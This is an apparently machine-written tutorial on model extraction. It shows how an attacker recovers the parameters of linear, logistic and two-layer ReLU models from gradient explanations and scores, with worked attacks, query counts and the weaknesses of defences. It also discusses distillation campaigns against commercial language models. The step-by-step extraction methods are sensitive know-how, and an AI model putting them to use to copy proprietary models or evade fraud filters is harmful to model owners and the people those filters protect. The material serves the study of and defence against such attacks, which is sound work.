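# Recovering a model's parameters from gradient and saliency explanations

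## What a query to a model gives away

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets by working through examples. The model takes a list of input features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability of default or the name of an object. Many companies keep the parameters on their own servers and charge customers to send inputs and receive outputs. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild such a model from its outputs. The secret model is called the target model, written f, and the attacker's imitation is called the copy.

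A service may also return an explanation with each prediction, typically a list of how much each feature mattered. Such a service is called an explanation API (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program query another). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, were the first to ask how much these explanations reveal about the model itself. They studied a hypothetical explanation API and ran their experiments on image classifiers they had trained themselves. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, had already extracted models from predictions alone. They did so on the live services of Amazon and BigML, using models from their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

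### Why owners keep models secret

The obvious reason to copy a model is to save money. Its developer has to collect and label data and search for a design that works, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the search often costs more than the final training run. Copying the model lets a competitor avoid most of these costs and lets a customer stop paying for queries.

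Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, in order to improve their own. The campaigns collected ordinary text, and their volume was one of the signs that distinguished them from normal use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that, by October, newer defences had cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99%. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries would leave much less to detect, which is one reason extraction researchers count queries carefully.

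Secrecy also protects decisions from gaming. If loan applicants learn that a lender's model penalises a third credit card, some will cancel a card the week before they apply, and the number of cards will become a less reliable predictor. Tramèr and colleagues likewise point out that someone who can reconstruct a spam, malware or fraud filter can often evade it.

Extracting a model's parameters can also expose its training data, which may include medical or financial records. Several known attacks infer facts about individual training examples, and many work better with access to the parameters than with queries alone. In a few model types, the parameters contain actual training examples, so a successful extraction reveals them directly.

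### Label, score and gradient queries

How fast an attacker learns depends on what each query returns. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that sorts colour pictures into 1,000 classes. Each picture is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 features.

A label query returns only the predicted class, such as "gazelle". With 1,000 possible classes, that is at most about 10 bits of information. A score query returns the model's numerical output, which for this classifier is 1,000 scores, one per class. Only 999 of them are independent if they are probabilities that sum to 1. A gradient query returns the input gradient at the chosen point, usually along with the score. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of an output with respect to each feature. Each derivative measures how fast that output changes when one feature changes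 slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of a single class's score therefore contains d numbers, where d is the number of features, which is 150,528 for this classifier.

Milli and colleagues show that a customer can approximate a gradient query with score queries by changing one feature slightly, dividing the change in the score by the change in the feature, and repeating this for every other feature. This takes d + 1 queries, one for each feature and one at the original point. For the classifier above, it takes 150,529 score queries to approximate the gradient that one gradient query returns for one class, though the same queries would also approximate the gradients of all 1,000 scores.

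Papers in this field use the same terms for queries that return different information. Tramèr and colleagues use the learning theorists' term "membership query" for a query that returns only a class label, while Milli and colleagues use it for one that returns the model's output value. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, describe the Milli experiments as comparing gradients with label queries. But the baseline copies in those experiments learned from the target's numerical outputs, so the experiments compared gradients with scores, which are a harder baseline to beat than labels. Oksuz and colleagues rightly warn about the term "black-box", which authors apply both to services that return only labels and to services that return full gradients, as long as the parameters stay hidden, even though these services are very different for an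 attacker.

### Input gradient and parameter gradient

The gradients used in explanations differ from those used to train models. Suppose a model has two features and two parameters, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its secret parameters are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. A customer queries the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and gets the output 4.

The input gradient measures how the output changes when the features change. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2, so the input gradient is (3, −2). The parameter gradient measures how the output changes when the parameters change and the input stays fixed. Raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, and raising w₂ by 0.1 raises it by 0.1, so the parameter gradient is (2, 1).

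In this example, the parameter gradient is the input, which the customer already knew. The input gradient is the pair of weights, which is all there is to recover from a linear model.

Training uses parameter gradients, which measure how the error on some examples would change with each parameter, and shifts the parameters to reduce that error. Explanations keep the parameters fixed and use input gradients instead. Researchers have separately studied how to reconstruct private data from the parameter gradients that computers exchange when they train a model jointly. Oksuz and colleagues leave that work out of their survey because nobody produces those gradients to explain a prediction.

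### Hidden units and cells

One very common kind of neural network is linear in pieces, though not as a whole. Each of its hidden units computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through the function max(u, 0), known as the ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the sum is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero; if it is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum unchanged. A two-layer ReLU network multiplies each hidden unit's output by its own weight and adds up the results.

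Here is a network with two features and two hidden units, A and B:

f(x) = 3·max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The inputs can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper, with x₁ running to the right and x₂ running up. Unit A switches on or off along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and unit B along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The two lines cross in the middle and divide the sheet into four wedges.

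| Wedge | Units on | f in this wedge | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A and B | 2x₁ + 4x₂ | (2, 4) |
| Top | A | 3x₁ + 3x₂ | (3, 3) |
| Left | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | B | −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |

Each wedge is a cell, a region in which the same hidden units are on. Inside a cell the network is a linear function, so its gradient is constant, and the gradient jumps at the border. A second gradient query in the same wedge therefore returns the same vector as the first and gives the attacker no new information. Larger networks can have a great many cells. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) notes that the number can grow exponentially even with a single hidden layer.

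The number of parameters grows far more slowly, which gives the attacker some hope. A two-layer network of this form with d features and h hidden units has dh + h parameters, because each hidden unit has d incoming weights and one outgoing weight. For images of 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784) and 100 hidden units, that is 78,500 parameters. If the network has a single output, a score query returns one number, so an attacker should expect to need at least about 78,500 queries. A gradient query that also returns the score supplies 785 numbers, which lowers the minimum to about 100 queries. Milli and colleagues use this kind of count to argue that gradients can reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly d. These counts are only minimums, and how close an attack gets to them depends on finding queries that land in new cells.

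### What explanation methods return

A list of 150,528 derivatives is hard to read, so explanation tools display the input gradient as a picture called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed a version for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their method computes the derivative of one class's score with respect to every colour value, drops the signs, keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel and draws the result as brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

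Other methods return something related:

- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, returns the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, which makes for a cleaner picture.
- Integrated gradients returns each feature's contribution to the change in output between a reference input (often a black image) and the actual one, added up from the gradients along the way.
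- SHAP returns each feature's share of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction over some background data, following a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.
- LIME returns the weights of a simple model, usually a linear one, that it fits to the target's outputs in the neighbourhood of the input.

SHAP and LIME can work from the model's outputs alone, without derivatives. All four methods can return about one number per feature, as the raw gradient does, but they are not equally dangerous because the numbers differ in how directly they depend on the parameters. Oksuz and colleagues conclude from their 25 studies that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe.

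### Three standards for a copy

Studies of extraction also define success differently. The strictest standard is exact recovery, in which the attacker finds parameters that give the same output as the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues call such a model "functionally equivalent". This standard does not require the parameters to match the target's, which no number of queries could guarantee. In the small network above, 3·max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and 1.5·max(2x₁ + 2x₂, 0) are the same function written with different numbers, and an attacker who sees only inputs, outputs and input gradients cannot tell which version the owner has stored.

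Fidelity, a looser standard, is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Equal test accuracy is the loosest of the three, since it requires only that the copy be right as often as the target.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Suppose a target sorts 1,000 test inputs into two classes and gets 100 wrong, and a copy gets a different 100 wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 200 inputs, so the copy's fidelity is 80%. A copy that made no errors would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it would not reproduce the target's mistakes.

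Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same set of clothing images, labeled by the target, and varied only the random elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the task was about 90%. The copies agreed on about 93% of the test images, but on only 59 to 66% of inputs made of pure random noise. Fixing all the random choices barely increased agreement, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable. Fidelity therefore depends heavily on which inputs are tested, so Tramèr and colleagues report one error rate for realistic test data and another for points spread evenly over the whole input space.

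The standard that matters depends on what the attacker wants. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants a free substitute for the service cares about accuracy, so a copy that corrects the target's errors is acceptable. An attacker doing reconnaissance, for example to evade a fraud filter, needs a copy that reproduces those errors in order to find and exploit them.

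Milli and colleagues use two of these standards in the same paper. Their theorem about two-layer networks guarantees exact recovery, while their experiments on larger image classifiers measure only the copy's test accuracy. A copy that matches its target's test accuracy would serve someone who wants to steal the model, but it may still give different outputs over much of the input space.

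## Linear and logistic models: one gradient is enough

Linear models are the easiest to copy from an explanation, and they are still common where firms must explain their decisions. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that banking rules on transparency and documentation push lenders towards linear models.

A linear model is a weighted sum of the features, usually with a constant b added:

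f(x) = w·x + b

Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. As in the earlier two-feature example, the input gradient is w at every point. An attacker can therefore recover the whole model from a single query that returns the gradient and the score, by reading w off the gradient and computing b = f(x) − w·x.

### Logistic models

A lender usually wants a probability, which a plain weighted sum cannot guarantee. A logistic model passes the sum through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number t into one between 0 and 1:

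p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The gradient now changes from point to point, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

gradient = p(1 − p) · w

The attacker knows p, because the service returns it, and can divide:

w = gradient / (p(1 − p))

To find b, the attacker undoes the sigmoid. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x + b, so

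b = ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x

Suppose a lender predicts default from annual income and total debts, both in units of $10,000, and the number of missed payments in the past year. A customer enters an income of $40,000, debts of $20,000 and one missed payment, so x = (4, 2, 1). The service returns p = 0.2 and the gradient (−0.08, 0.128, 0.192).

1. The slope is p(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
2. Dividing the gradient by 0.16 gives w = (−0.5, 0.8, 1.2).
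3. The log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, and w·x = −2 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 0.8, so b = −1.386 − 0.8 = −2.186.

The customer can now compute the lender's predicted probability of default for any applicant. An applicant with an income of $20,000, debts of $30,000 and no missed payments has log-odds of −1 + 2.4 − 2.186 = −0.786, which is a 31.3% probability. The customer can also work out that paying off about $4,400 of debt would lower their own probability from 20% to 15%.

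### Copying the same model from scores

Without gradients, the attacker can still use the log-odds. Each score gives one equation, ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, which is linear in the d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues call this equation solving and show that d + 1 scores are necessary and sufficient if the queried points are linearly independent. The credit model needs four scores. A query with every feature at zero gives b, and each of three more queries, with a single feature set to 1, gives b plus that feature's weight.

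Tramèr and colleagues used random points instead. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. Across their two-class data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries did not depend on the size of the training set. The copies agreed with their targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth.

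The number of queries a gradient saves therefore depends on the number of features. For the credit model, one query replaces four. For the models in those experiments, a gradient would have saved about 40 queries on average, which would not have made recovery much easier. The saving is larger for images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Milli and colleagues compare one gradient query (with its score) to 784 score queries. Their formula leaves out the constant b; including it raises the number of score queries to 785.

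### Copying it from labels

If a service returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a method that starts from one approved and one refused input. The attacker changes the features of one input to match the other, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's old and new values to find where the label flips, moves the feature one unit past that point, and measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the label back.

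Suppose this first feature is debt. Raising it by $10,000 from the boundary adds 0.8 to the weighted sum, and an extra $16,000 of income cancels that. The weight on income is therefore −1/1.6 = −0.625 times the weight on debt, which matches the weights of −0.5 for income and 0.8 for debt.

Each halving adds only one binary digit of precision, so the search is slow. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 label queries per model on average, 50 times as many as with scores. They also tried repeatedly training a copy and querying the points where its predictions were least certain. This method needed 827 queries on average to match the target on over 99% of tested inputs.

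Labels also leave the scale of the weights unknown. If the lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 50%, doubling w and b leaves every decision unchanged but lowers the first customer's probability from 20% to 5.9%. A copy built from labels can reproduce all the lender's decisions and still get the probabilities wrong.

Counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input that would have received the opposite decision, find the boundary much faster. Otto and colleagues prove that a single nearest counterfactual reveals a linear model's exact boundary if the service measures straight-line distance. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change from the input to the counterfactual points along w or directly against it. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in the features, the nearest counterfactual can usually be reached by changing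 only one feature, and their bound rises to d + 1 queries. Neither case reveals the scale of the weights.

### Several classes

A model that chooses among K classes has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class. It computes a weighted sum z_k = w_k·x + b_k for each class and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The gradient of one class's probability is

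gradient of p_k = p_k (w_k − w̄), where w̄ = p₁w₁ + … + p_K w_K

The vector w̄ is the average of the classes' weight vectors, weighted by each class's probability at the queried point. Dividing the gradient of p_k by p_k gives w_k − w̄. Since w̄ is the same for every class at that point, the gradients of all K probabilities there give all the weight vectors up to a common shift.

The shift does not change the copy's probabilities. Adding the same vector v to every w_k adds v·x to every sum, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and this factor cancels in the fraction. The scores also give the constants, since ln p_k − (w_k − w̄)·x equals b_k plus a number that is the same for every class and cancels in the same way.

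The attacker needs more queries if the service explains only the top class. If the service still returns all K probabilities, each query gives one equation relating the K weight vectors, with coefficients the attacker knows. Adding the same vector to all K weight vectors doesn't change the probabilities, so the attacker can set one of them to zero. That leaves K − 1 unknown vectors, which require K − 1 queries at points where the probabilities differ enough to make the equations independent. If the service also withholds the other classes' probabilities, the attacker no longer knows the coefficients and has to solve non-linear equations numerically.

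For a ten-class model of the MNIST digits, with constants, the counts are:

| What each query returns | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| All ten probabilities and all ten gradients | 1 |
| All ten probabilities and the top class's gradient | 9 |
| The top class's probability and gradient | at least 9 |
| All ten probabilities, no gradient | 785 |

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) shows the property of softmax models behind the last row, which is that the difference between two classes' log-probabilities is a linear function of x. With ten classes, one score query therefore gives a linear equation for each of nine differences, and d + 1 queries are enough for any number of classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead fitted the non-linear equations numerically, using K(d + 1) queries. For a ten-class model with 64 features, they used 650 queries, though 65 would be enough with precise scores.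 Comparing gradients with the 650-query figure would exaggerate their advantage tenfold.

Milli and colleagues' formula covers only two classes, but the simple model in their MNIST experiment had ten. By the count above, one query identifies such a model only if it returns the gradients of at least nine classes. The tenth can be worked out from the other nine because the ten gradients sum to zero.

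### What breaks the recovery

The division by p(1 − p) magnifies rounding errors when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the customer had entered an income of $200,000, no debts and no missed payments. The model's probability of default is then 0.0000051, and the gradient is (−0.0000025, 0.0000041, 0.0000061). A service that rounds to five decimal places returns p = 0.00001 and the gradient (0, 0, 0.00001). The formula then gives weights of (0, 0, 1) instead of (−0.5, 0.8, 1.2).

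This problem is easy to work around, because the attacker can detect it from the returned probability and try other feature values until the probability is closer to 0.5. At p = 0.2, rounding the gradient to five decimals changes each recovered weight by at most about 0.00003. Even with two decimals, the first customer's gradient becomes (−0.08, 0.13, 0.19) and the recovered weights are (−0.5, 0.81, 1.19). If the service instead differentiates the weighted sum before the sigmoid, the problem doesn't arise, because that gradient is w at every point.

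Rounding can distort a recovered weight more when the feature is measured in small units. If the lender recorded debts in dollars, the weight on debt would be 0.00008 and the matching entry in the first customer's gradient would be 0.0000128. Rounding that entry to five decimal places gives 0.00001, which makes the recovered weight 22% too small. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits would not have this effect.

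Rounding the scores does little to stop equation-solving attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of their softmax models to four or five decimals, the attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. At the time, BigML returned five decimals and Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

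Some services might rescale the gradient to unit length, which hides its size but keeps its direction. The credit model's gradient would always be (−0.328, 0.524, 0.786), which is w divided by its length. The length of w and the constant b remain unknown, but the log-odds are linear in both, so two scores at suitable points determine them. The defence therefore raises the number of queries needed from one to two. Many heat maps also drop the signs, which hides more.

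If the score is withheld, a linear model's gradient still gives w, but no number of gradient queries can reveal b, because adding a constant to the output leaves every gradient unchanged. The length of a logistic model's gradient depends on p, and therefore on b. The gradient is longest where p = 0.5, and there it equals w/4. An attacker needs a short search, instead of a single query, along the gradient's direction to find where its length peaks. Multiplying the gradient there by four gives w, and solving w·x + b = 0 at that point gives b.

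Preprocessing can be a bigger obstacle. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The output is then constant within a bin and jumps at the edges, so the gradient with respect to the original feature is zero almost everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues had to find the bin edges as well as solve for the weights. This took 278 score queries for a model with two original features, compared with the three that would have been enough without bins.

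All of these calculations also assume that the attacker knows the type of model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that if a function is known to be linear, its value and gradient at one point identify it exactly. If the function may instead be very close to linear but with tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point may reflect only the ripple there. They prove that the gradient then does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions the target could be.

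An attacker who is unsure whether the model is linear can use one more query to compare the copy's prediction with the service's answer at a new point. The new point should be far from the first, because a ReLU network is also linear within each cell. A copy of such a network made from one gradient would pass the test anywhere in the same cell and fail outside it.

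## Two-layer ReLU networks: exact recovery by searching for changes in the gradient

One gradient describes only one cell of a ReLU network, but Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can still recover a whole two-layer network by looking for the places where the gradient changes. Their theorem covers targets of the form

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

where A_i is the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit i and w_i is its outgoing weight. Papers call the vectors A_i rows, because together they form the rows of a weight matrix.

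For a network with h hidden units and a failure probability δ chosen by the attacker, the attack recovers the network exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs O(h log(h/δ)) queries, meaning at most a fixed multiple of h log(h/δ), and each query returns the score and the gradient. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so a network with 100 hidden units takes about as many queries with 150,528 features as with 784.

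The theorem rests on five assumptions, the last two of which are built into the set-up:

- Every row has length 1. This costs nothing, because the outgoing weight can absorb the row's length.
- No two rows are collinear. Units with collinear rows switch at the same border, and the attack has to see each unit switch separately. A number c > 0 measures the margin: A_i·A_j must stay between −(1 − c) and 1 − c for every pair.
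- The rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This stops changes in the gradient from cancelling out.
- The units have no biases, which are constants added inside the max. Every border then passes through the origin, so x and −x lie on opposite sides of all of them.
- Arithmetic is exact. The attacker can test whether two gradients are equal and can query points that lie extremely close together.

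Independence is the most restrictive of these. A space with d dimensions can have at most d independent vectors, so the network can have no more hidden units than input features. The limit is 784 hidden units for an MNIST network and three for a credit model with three features.

### The search along a line

At any point, the gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that are on. When the attacker crosses a border, one unit i switches, and its term enters or leaves the sum. The gradient therefore changes by w_i A_i if the unit turns on and by −w_i A_i if it turns off.

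To recover all the contributions up to sign, the attacker needs a pair of points on either side of every border. A single straight line provides them. The attacker draws two random vectors u and v, with normally distributed entries, and queries points of the form u + tv for different numbers t. Along this line the weighted sum of unit i is A_i·u + t(A_i·v), which rises or falls steadily with t and so passes through zero exactly once, at

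t_i = −(A_i·u)/(A_i·v)

The line crosses all h borders, one at a time, and the attacker finds the crossings by binary search:

1. Start with the range from t = −l to t = l, for some large l.
2. Compare the gradient at the left end with the gradient at the midpoint. If they differ, keep the left half. If they are equal, keep the right half.
3. Repeat until the remaining interval is no wider than a small number ε, and record the gradient at its right end minus the gradient at its left end.
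4. Start again with the range from the right end of that interval to l.

Each search finds the leftmost change that remains, so h searches find them all.

The second step relies on independence. The gradients at two points on the line differ by the sum of the contributions of the units that switch between them, each with a plus or minus sign. Independent vectors cannot sum to zero with these signs, so equal gradients mean that no unit has switched.

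Once an interval contains only one change, the difference between the gradients at its ends is exactly w_i A_i or its negative, so the attacker does not need to halve the interval further to locate the change precisely. In the label attack on linear models, by contrast, every extra digit of a weight requires more queries.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a target with w = (2, −1), A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that

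f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0)

Suppose the attacker draws u = (−1, 2) and v = (1, −1), which gives the line (−1 + t, 2 − t). On this line, unit 1's weighted sum is −1 + t, so the unit turns on at t = 1. Unit 2's weighted sum is 1 − 0.2t, so that unit turns off at t = 5.

| Position on the line | Units on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below 1 | 2 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| t between 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 | (1.4, −0.8) |
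| t above 5 | 1 | (2, 0) |

The attacker sees only the gradients at the points queried. Let the search run from t = −6 to t = 6 and stop when the interval is no wider than 1. The gradients at −6 and 0 are equal, so the change lies to the right of 0. The gradient at 3 differs from the one at 0, and so does the gradient at 1.5, which narrows the interval to between 0 and 1.5. The gradient at 0.75 equals the one at 0, so the interval shrinks to between 0.75 and 1.5, and the search stops. The difference is

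(1.4, −0.8) − (−0.6, −0.8) = (2, 0)

The next search starts at 1.5, queries 3.75, 4.875 and 5.4375, and stops with the interval from 4.875 to 5.4375. This time the difference is

(2, 0) − (1.4, −0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)

The attacker has made nine gradient queries, including one at the right end of the range. The vector (2, 0) is unit 1's contribution. The vector (0.6, 0.8) is unit 2's contribution with its sign reversed, because that unit turned off, but the attacker does not know this yet.

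### Settling the signs

Jagielski and colleagues explain that no measurement close to a border can settle the sign, because it shows that a unit switches there but not on which side the unit is on. The reason is an identity that holds for every number m:

max(m, 0) − max(−m, 0) = m

Two units that are active on opposite sides of the same border differ by a linear function, which has a constant gradient. Near that border, the attacker cannot tell which side the unit is active on, because the remaining units could supply the linear difference.

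Milli and colleagues determine the signs from 2h scores. If z_i is the difference recovered for unit i, that unit of the target must be ±max(z_i·x, 0) or ±max(−z_i·x, 0). The attacker therefore gives max(z_i·x, 0) and max(−z_i·x, 0) an unknown coefficient each, for every unit, and solves for the 2h coefficients using the scores at h points inside one cell and at the negatives of those points. The attacker already knows every border, so it can choose the points without making any queries.

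In the example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) lie in the same cell, and their scores are 0.6 and 2. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the coefficients of max(2x₁, 0) and max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0), the attacker has

2s₁ + 1.4s₂ = 0.6
4s₁ + 2s₂ = 2

The solution is s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1. The scores at (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) are both zero, so the coefficients of the two reversed functions are zero too. The copy is max(2x₁, 0) − max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0), which equals the target everywhere.

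Two gradients can replace the 2h scores:

1. The gradient at a point x is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on. Since each contribution is z_i or −z_i, the gradient is a sum of the vectors z_i with coefficients 0, 1 or −1.
2. The vectors z_i are independent, so only one set of coefficients fits, and the attacker can compute it.
3. A coefficient of 1 means that unit i is on at x and contributes z_i. A coefficient of −1 means that it is on and contributes −z_i. A coefficient of 0 means that it is off.
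4. Without biases, every unit that is off at x is on at −x. The gradient at −x therefore settles the signs that the gradient at x left open.

At x = (1, 1) both units are on, so the gradient is 1·(2, 0) + (−1)·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). The units contribute (2, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). To separate w₂ from A₂, the attacker takes the dot product of (−0.6, −0.8) and x, which is −1.4. This equals w₂(A₂·x), and A₂·x is positive because the unit is on, so w₂ must be negative. Since the contribution has length 1, w₂ = −1 and A₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

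This works because the attacker can calculate the score from the gradient when the network has no biases. Each active unit adds w_i A_i·x to the output, so f(x) is the dot product of x and the gradient at x. The gradients of two opposite cells are therefore enough to calculate all 2h scores.

The gradients already collected in the search are enough to determine the signs, because each unit switches once along the line and is therefore on at exactly one end. In the example, the gradient is −1 times (0.6, 0.8) at the left end and 1 times (2, 0) at the right end, which gives both signs. Using the ends of the line also works for units with biases, which can be on at both x and −x. The biases can be recovered from the scores. Inside a cell, f(x) minus the gradient times x is a constant, and its jump at a border equals the unit's bias times its outgoing weight, with the same unknown sign as the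 jump in the gradient.

In *Lecture 19*, notes from an MIT course, Ozer and Yun (2026) give a test for the sign of z_i, one unit at a time. The attacker picks a point x where z_i·x is positive and every other z_j·x is zero, so that only unit i can affect the output. If f(x) is positive, they keep the sign of z_i, and otherwise they reverse it. This rule is right only for units with positive outgoing weights. If the line in the example had run in the opposite direction, the search would have returned (−0.6, −0.8) for unit 2, which is already correct. The test point (0, −1) gives a score of zero, so the rule wrongly reverses the sign. Another query at (0, 1) gives −0.8 and corrects the mistake.

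### What goes wrong when the rows are dependent

The following network has two features and three hidden units, so its rows cannot be independent:

f(x) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − 1.01x₂, 0) − max(2x₁ − 2.01x₂, 0)

The rows do not have length 1, to keep the numbers simple. Along the line (t, 1), the units turn on at t = 1, t = 1.01 and t = 1.005. The output is zero up to t = 1, rises to 0.005, then falls back to zero at t = 1.01 and stays there because the three contributions add up to zero. A binary search from −100 to 100 finds a zero gradient at both ends and at the midpoint, so it can't determine which half contains the bump. To be sure of hitting the bump, the attacker would have to query points no more than 0.01 apart, which takes about 20,000 queries.

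In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) use a bump of this kind, built from units with biases, to show why binary search cannot work for every two-layer network. A bump can be arbitrarily narrow, so no fixed number of queries guarantees exact recovery of every such network. Their attack produces an approximate copy instead. It divides the line into equal intervals, collects the differences between the gradients at their midpoints, and fits a weighted combination of the resulting units to the target. The copy has a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, and the number of score queries grows polynomially with the size of the network and the required accuracy. Ozer and Yun cite this result as proof that the assumptions of Milli and colleagues are unnecessary, but that is true only if the attacker accepts an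 approximate copy.

Exact recovery is also possible without independent rows. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, exactly recover two-layer networks with biases and any number of hidden units, except in special cases, such as when two pieces of the function along a line are identical. Random weights produce these cases with probability zero, and Daniely and Granot argue that training is unlikely to produce them, although pruning (deleting some of a network's weights to make it smaller) might.

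With more hidden units than features, the attacker can no longer determine the signs from a gradient, because several sets of coefficients may fit it. Daniely and Granot instead choose each unit's sign arbitrarily. By the identity above, each wrong choice leaves a linear error, so the total error is also linear. They recover it by measuring the difference between target and copy near one random point, then add it to the copy.

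Suppose the attacker in the example had chosen the wrong sign for unit 2's input weights and used −max(−0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0). The target minus the copy would be −0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ everywhere, and one gradient query at any point away from the borders would reveal this function.

Sometimes the direction of the units has no right answer. For any numbers m and n,

max(m, 0) + max(n, 0) + max(−m − n, 0) = max(−m, 0) + max(−n, 0) + max(m + n, 0)

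because the two sides differ by m + n − (m + n) = 0. A network with three such units computes the same function when all of them face the other way. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Petzka and colleagues (2020) and Ramakrishnan (2026) with the full classification of such ambiguities in two-layer networks. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), they showed that the function almost always determines the parameters up to the order of the units and their scaling, with exceptions where several units combine into a linear function. For most two-layer networks, then, exact recovery of the function also reveals the owner's weights, apart from that order and scaling.

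### How often the search fails

The search can fail in two ways. A change may lie outside the range from −l to l, or two changes may lie within ε of each other, so the attacker may mistake the sum of their contributions for a single one. Milli and colleagues bound the probability of each failure.

The position t_i is the ratio of two independent, normally distributed numbers with equal spread. Such a ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values fairly often. Their Lemma 3 states that

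P(|t_i| ≥ l) ≤ 2/(πl)

For two changes to lie close together, the numerator in the formula for t_i − t_j must be small or the denominator large. Lemma 2 bounds these probabilities separately and adds them, which gives

P(|t_i − t_j| ≤ ε) ≤ 3^(4/3) (ε/c)^(2/3)

The margin c appears because nearly parallel borders tend to cross the line at nearly the same place.

The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With h units and fewer than h² pairs,

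P(failure) ≤ 3^(4/3) (ε/c)^(2/3) h² + 2h/(πl)

The published proof has a sign error here. It sets δ equal to the first term minus the second, when the two should be added, and then solves for ε with l = h². For h = 100, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the printed formula for ε guarantees only that the failure probability is at most about 8%, not 1%. With l = h², the second term is 2/(πh) for any ε, so the bound for a network with ten hidden units can't fall below 6.4%.

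The theorem survives, because the attacker can choose l and ε so that each term equals δ/2:

l = 4h/(πδ)
ε = c (δ/(2·3^(4/3) h²))^(3/2)

Each unit takes about log₂(2l/ε) halvings, a number that grows in proportion to log(h/(cδ)). Milli and colleagues treat c as a constant and leave it out of their bound, while Ozer and Yun leave out δ and write the bound as O(h log(h/c)).

For h = 100, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, these formulas give l ≈ 12,700 and ε ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹². Each unit takes about 52 halvings, so the whole search takes about 5,200 gradient queries. This ε is close to the limit of double precision, the usual 64-bit number format. Near t = 12,700, neighbouring numbers in that format are 1.8 × 10⁻¹² apart, so an interval of width ε spans only about two steps.

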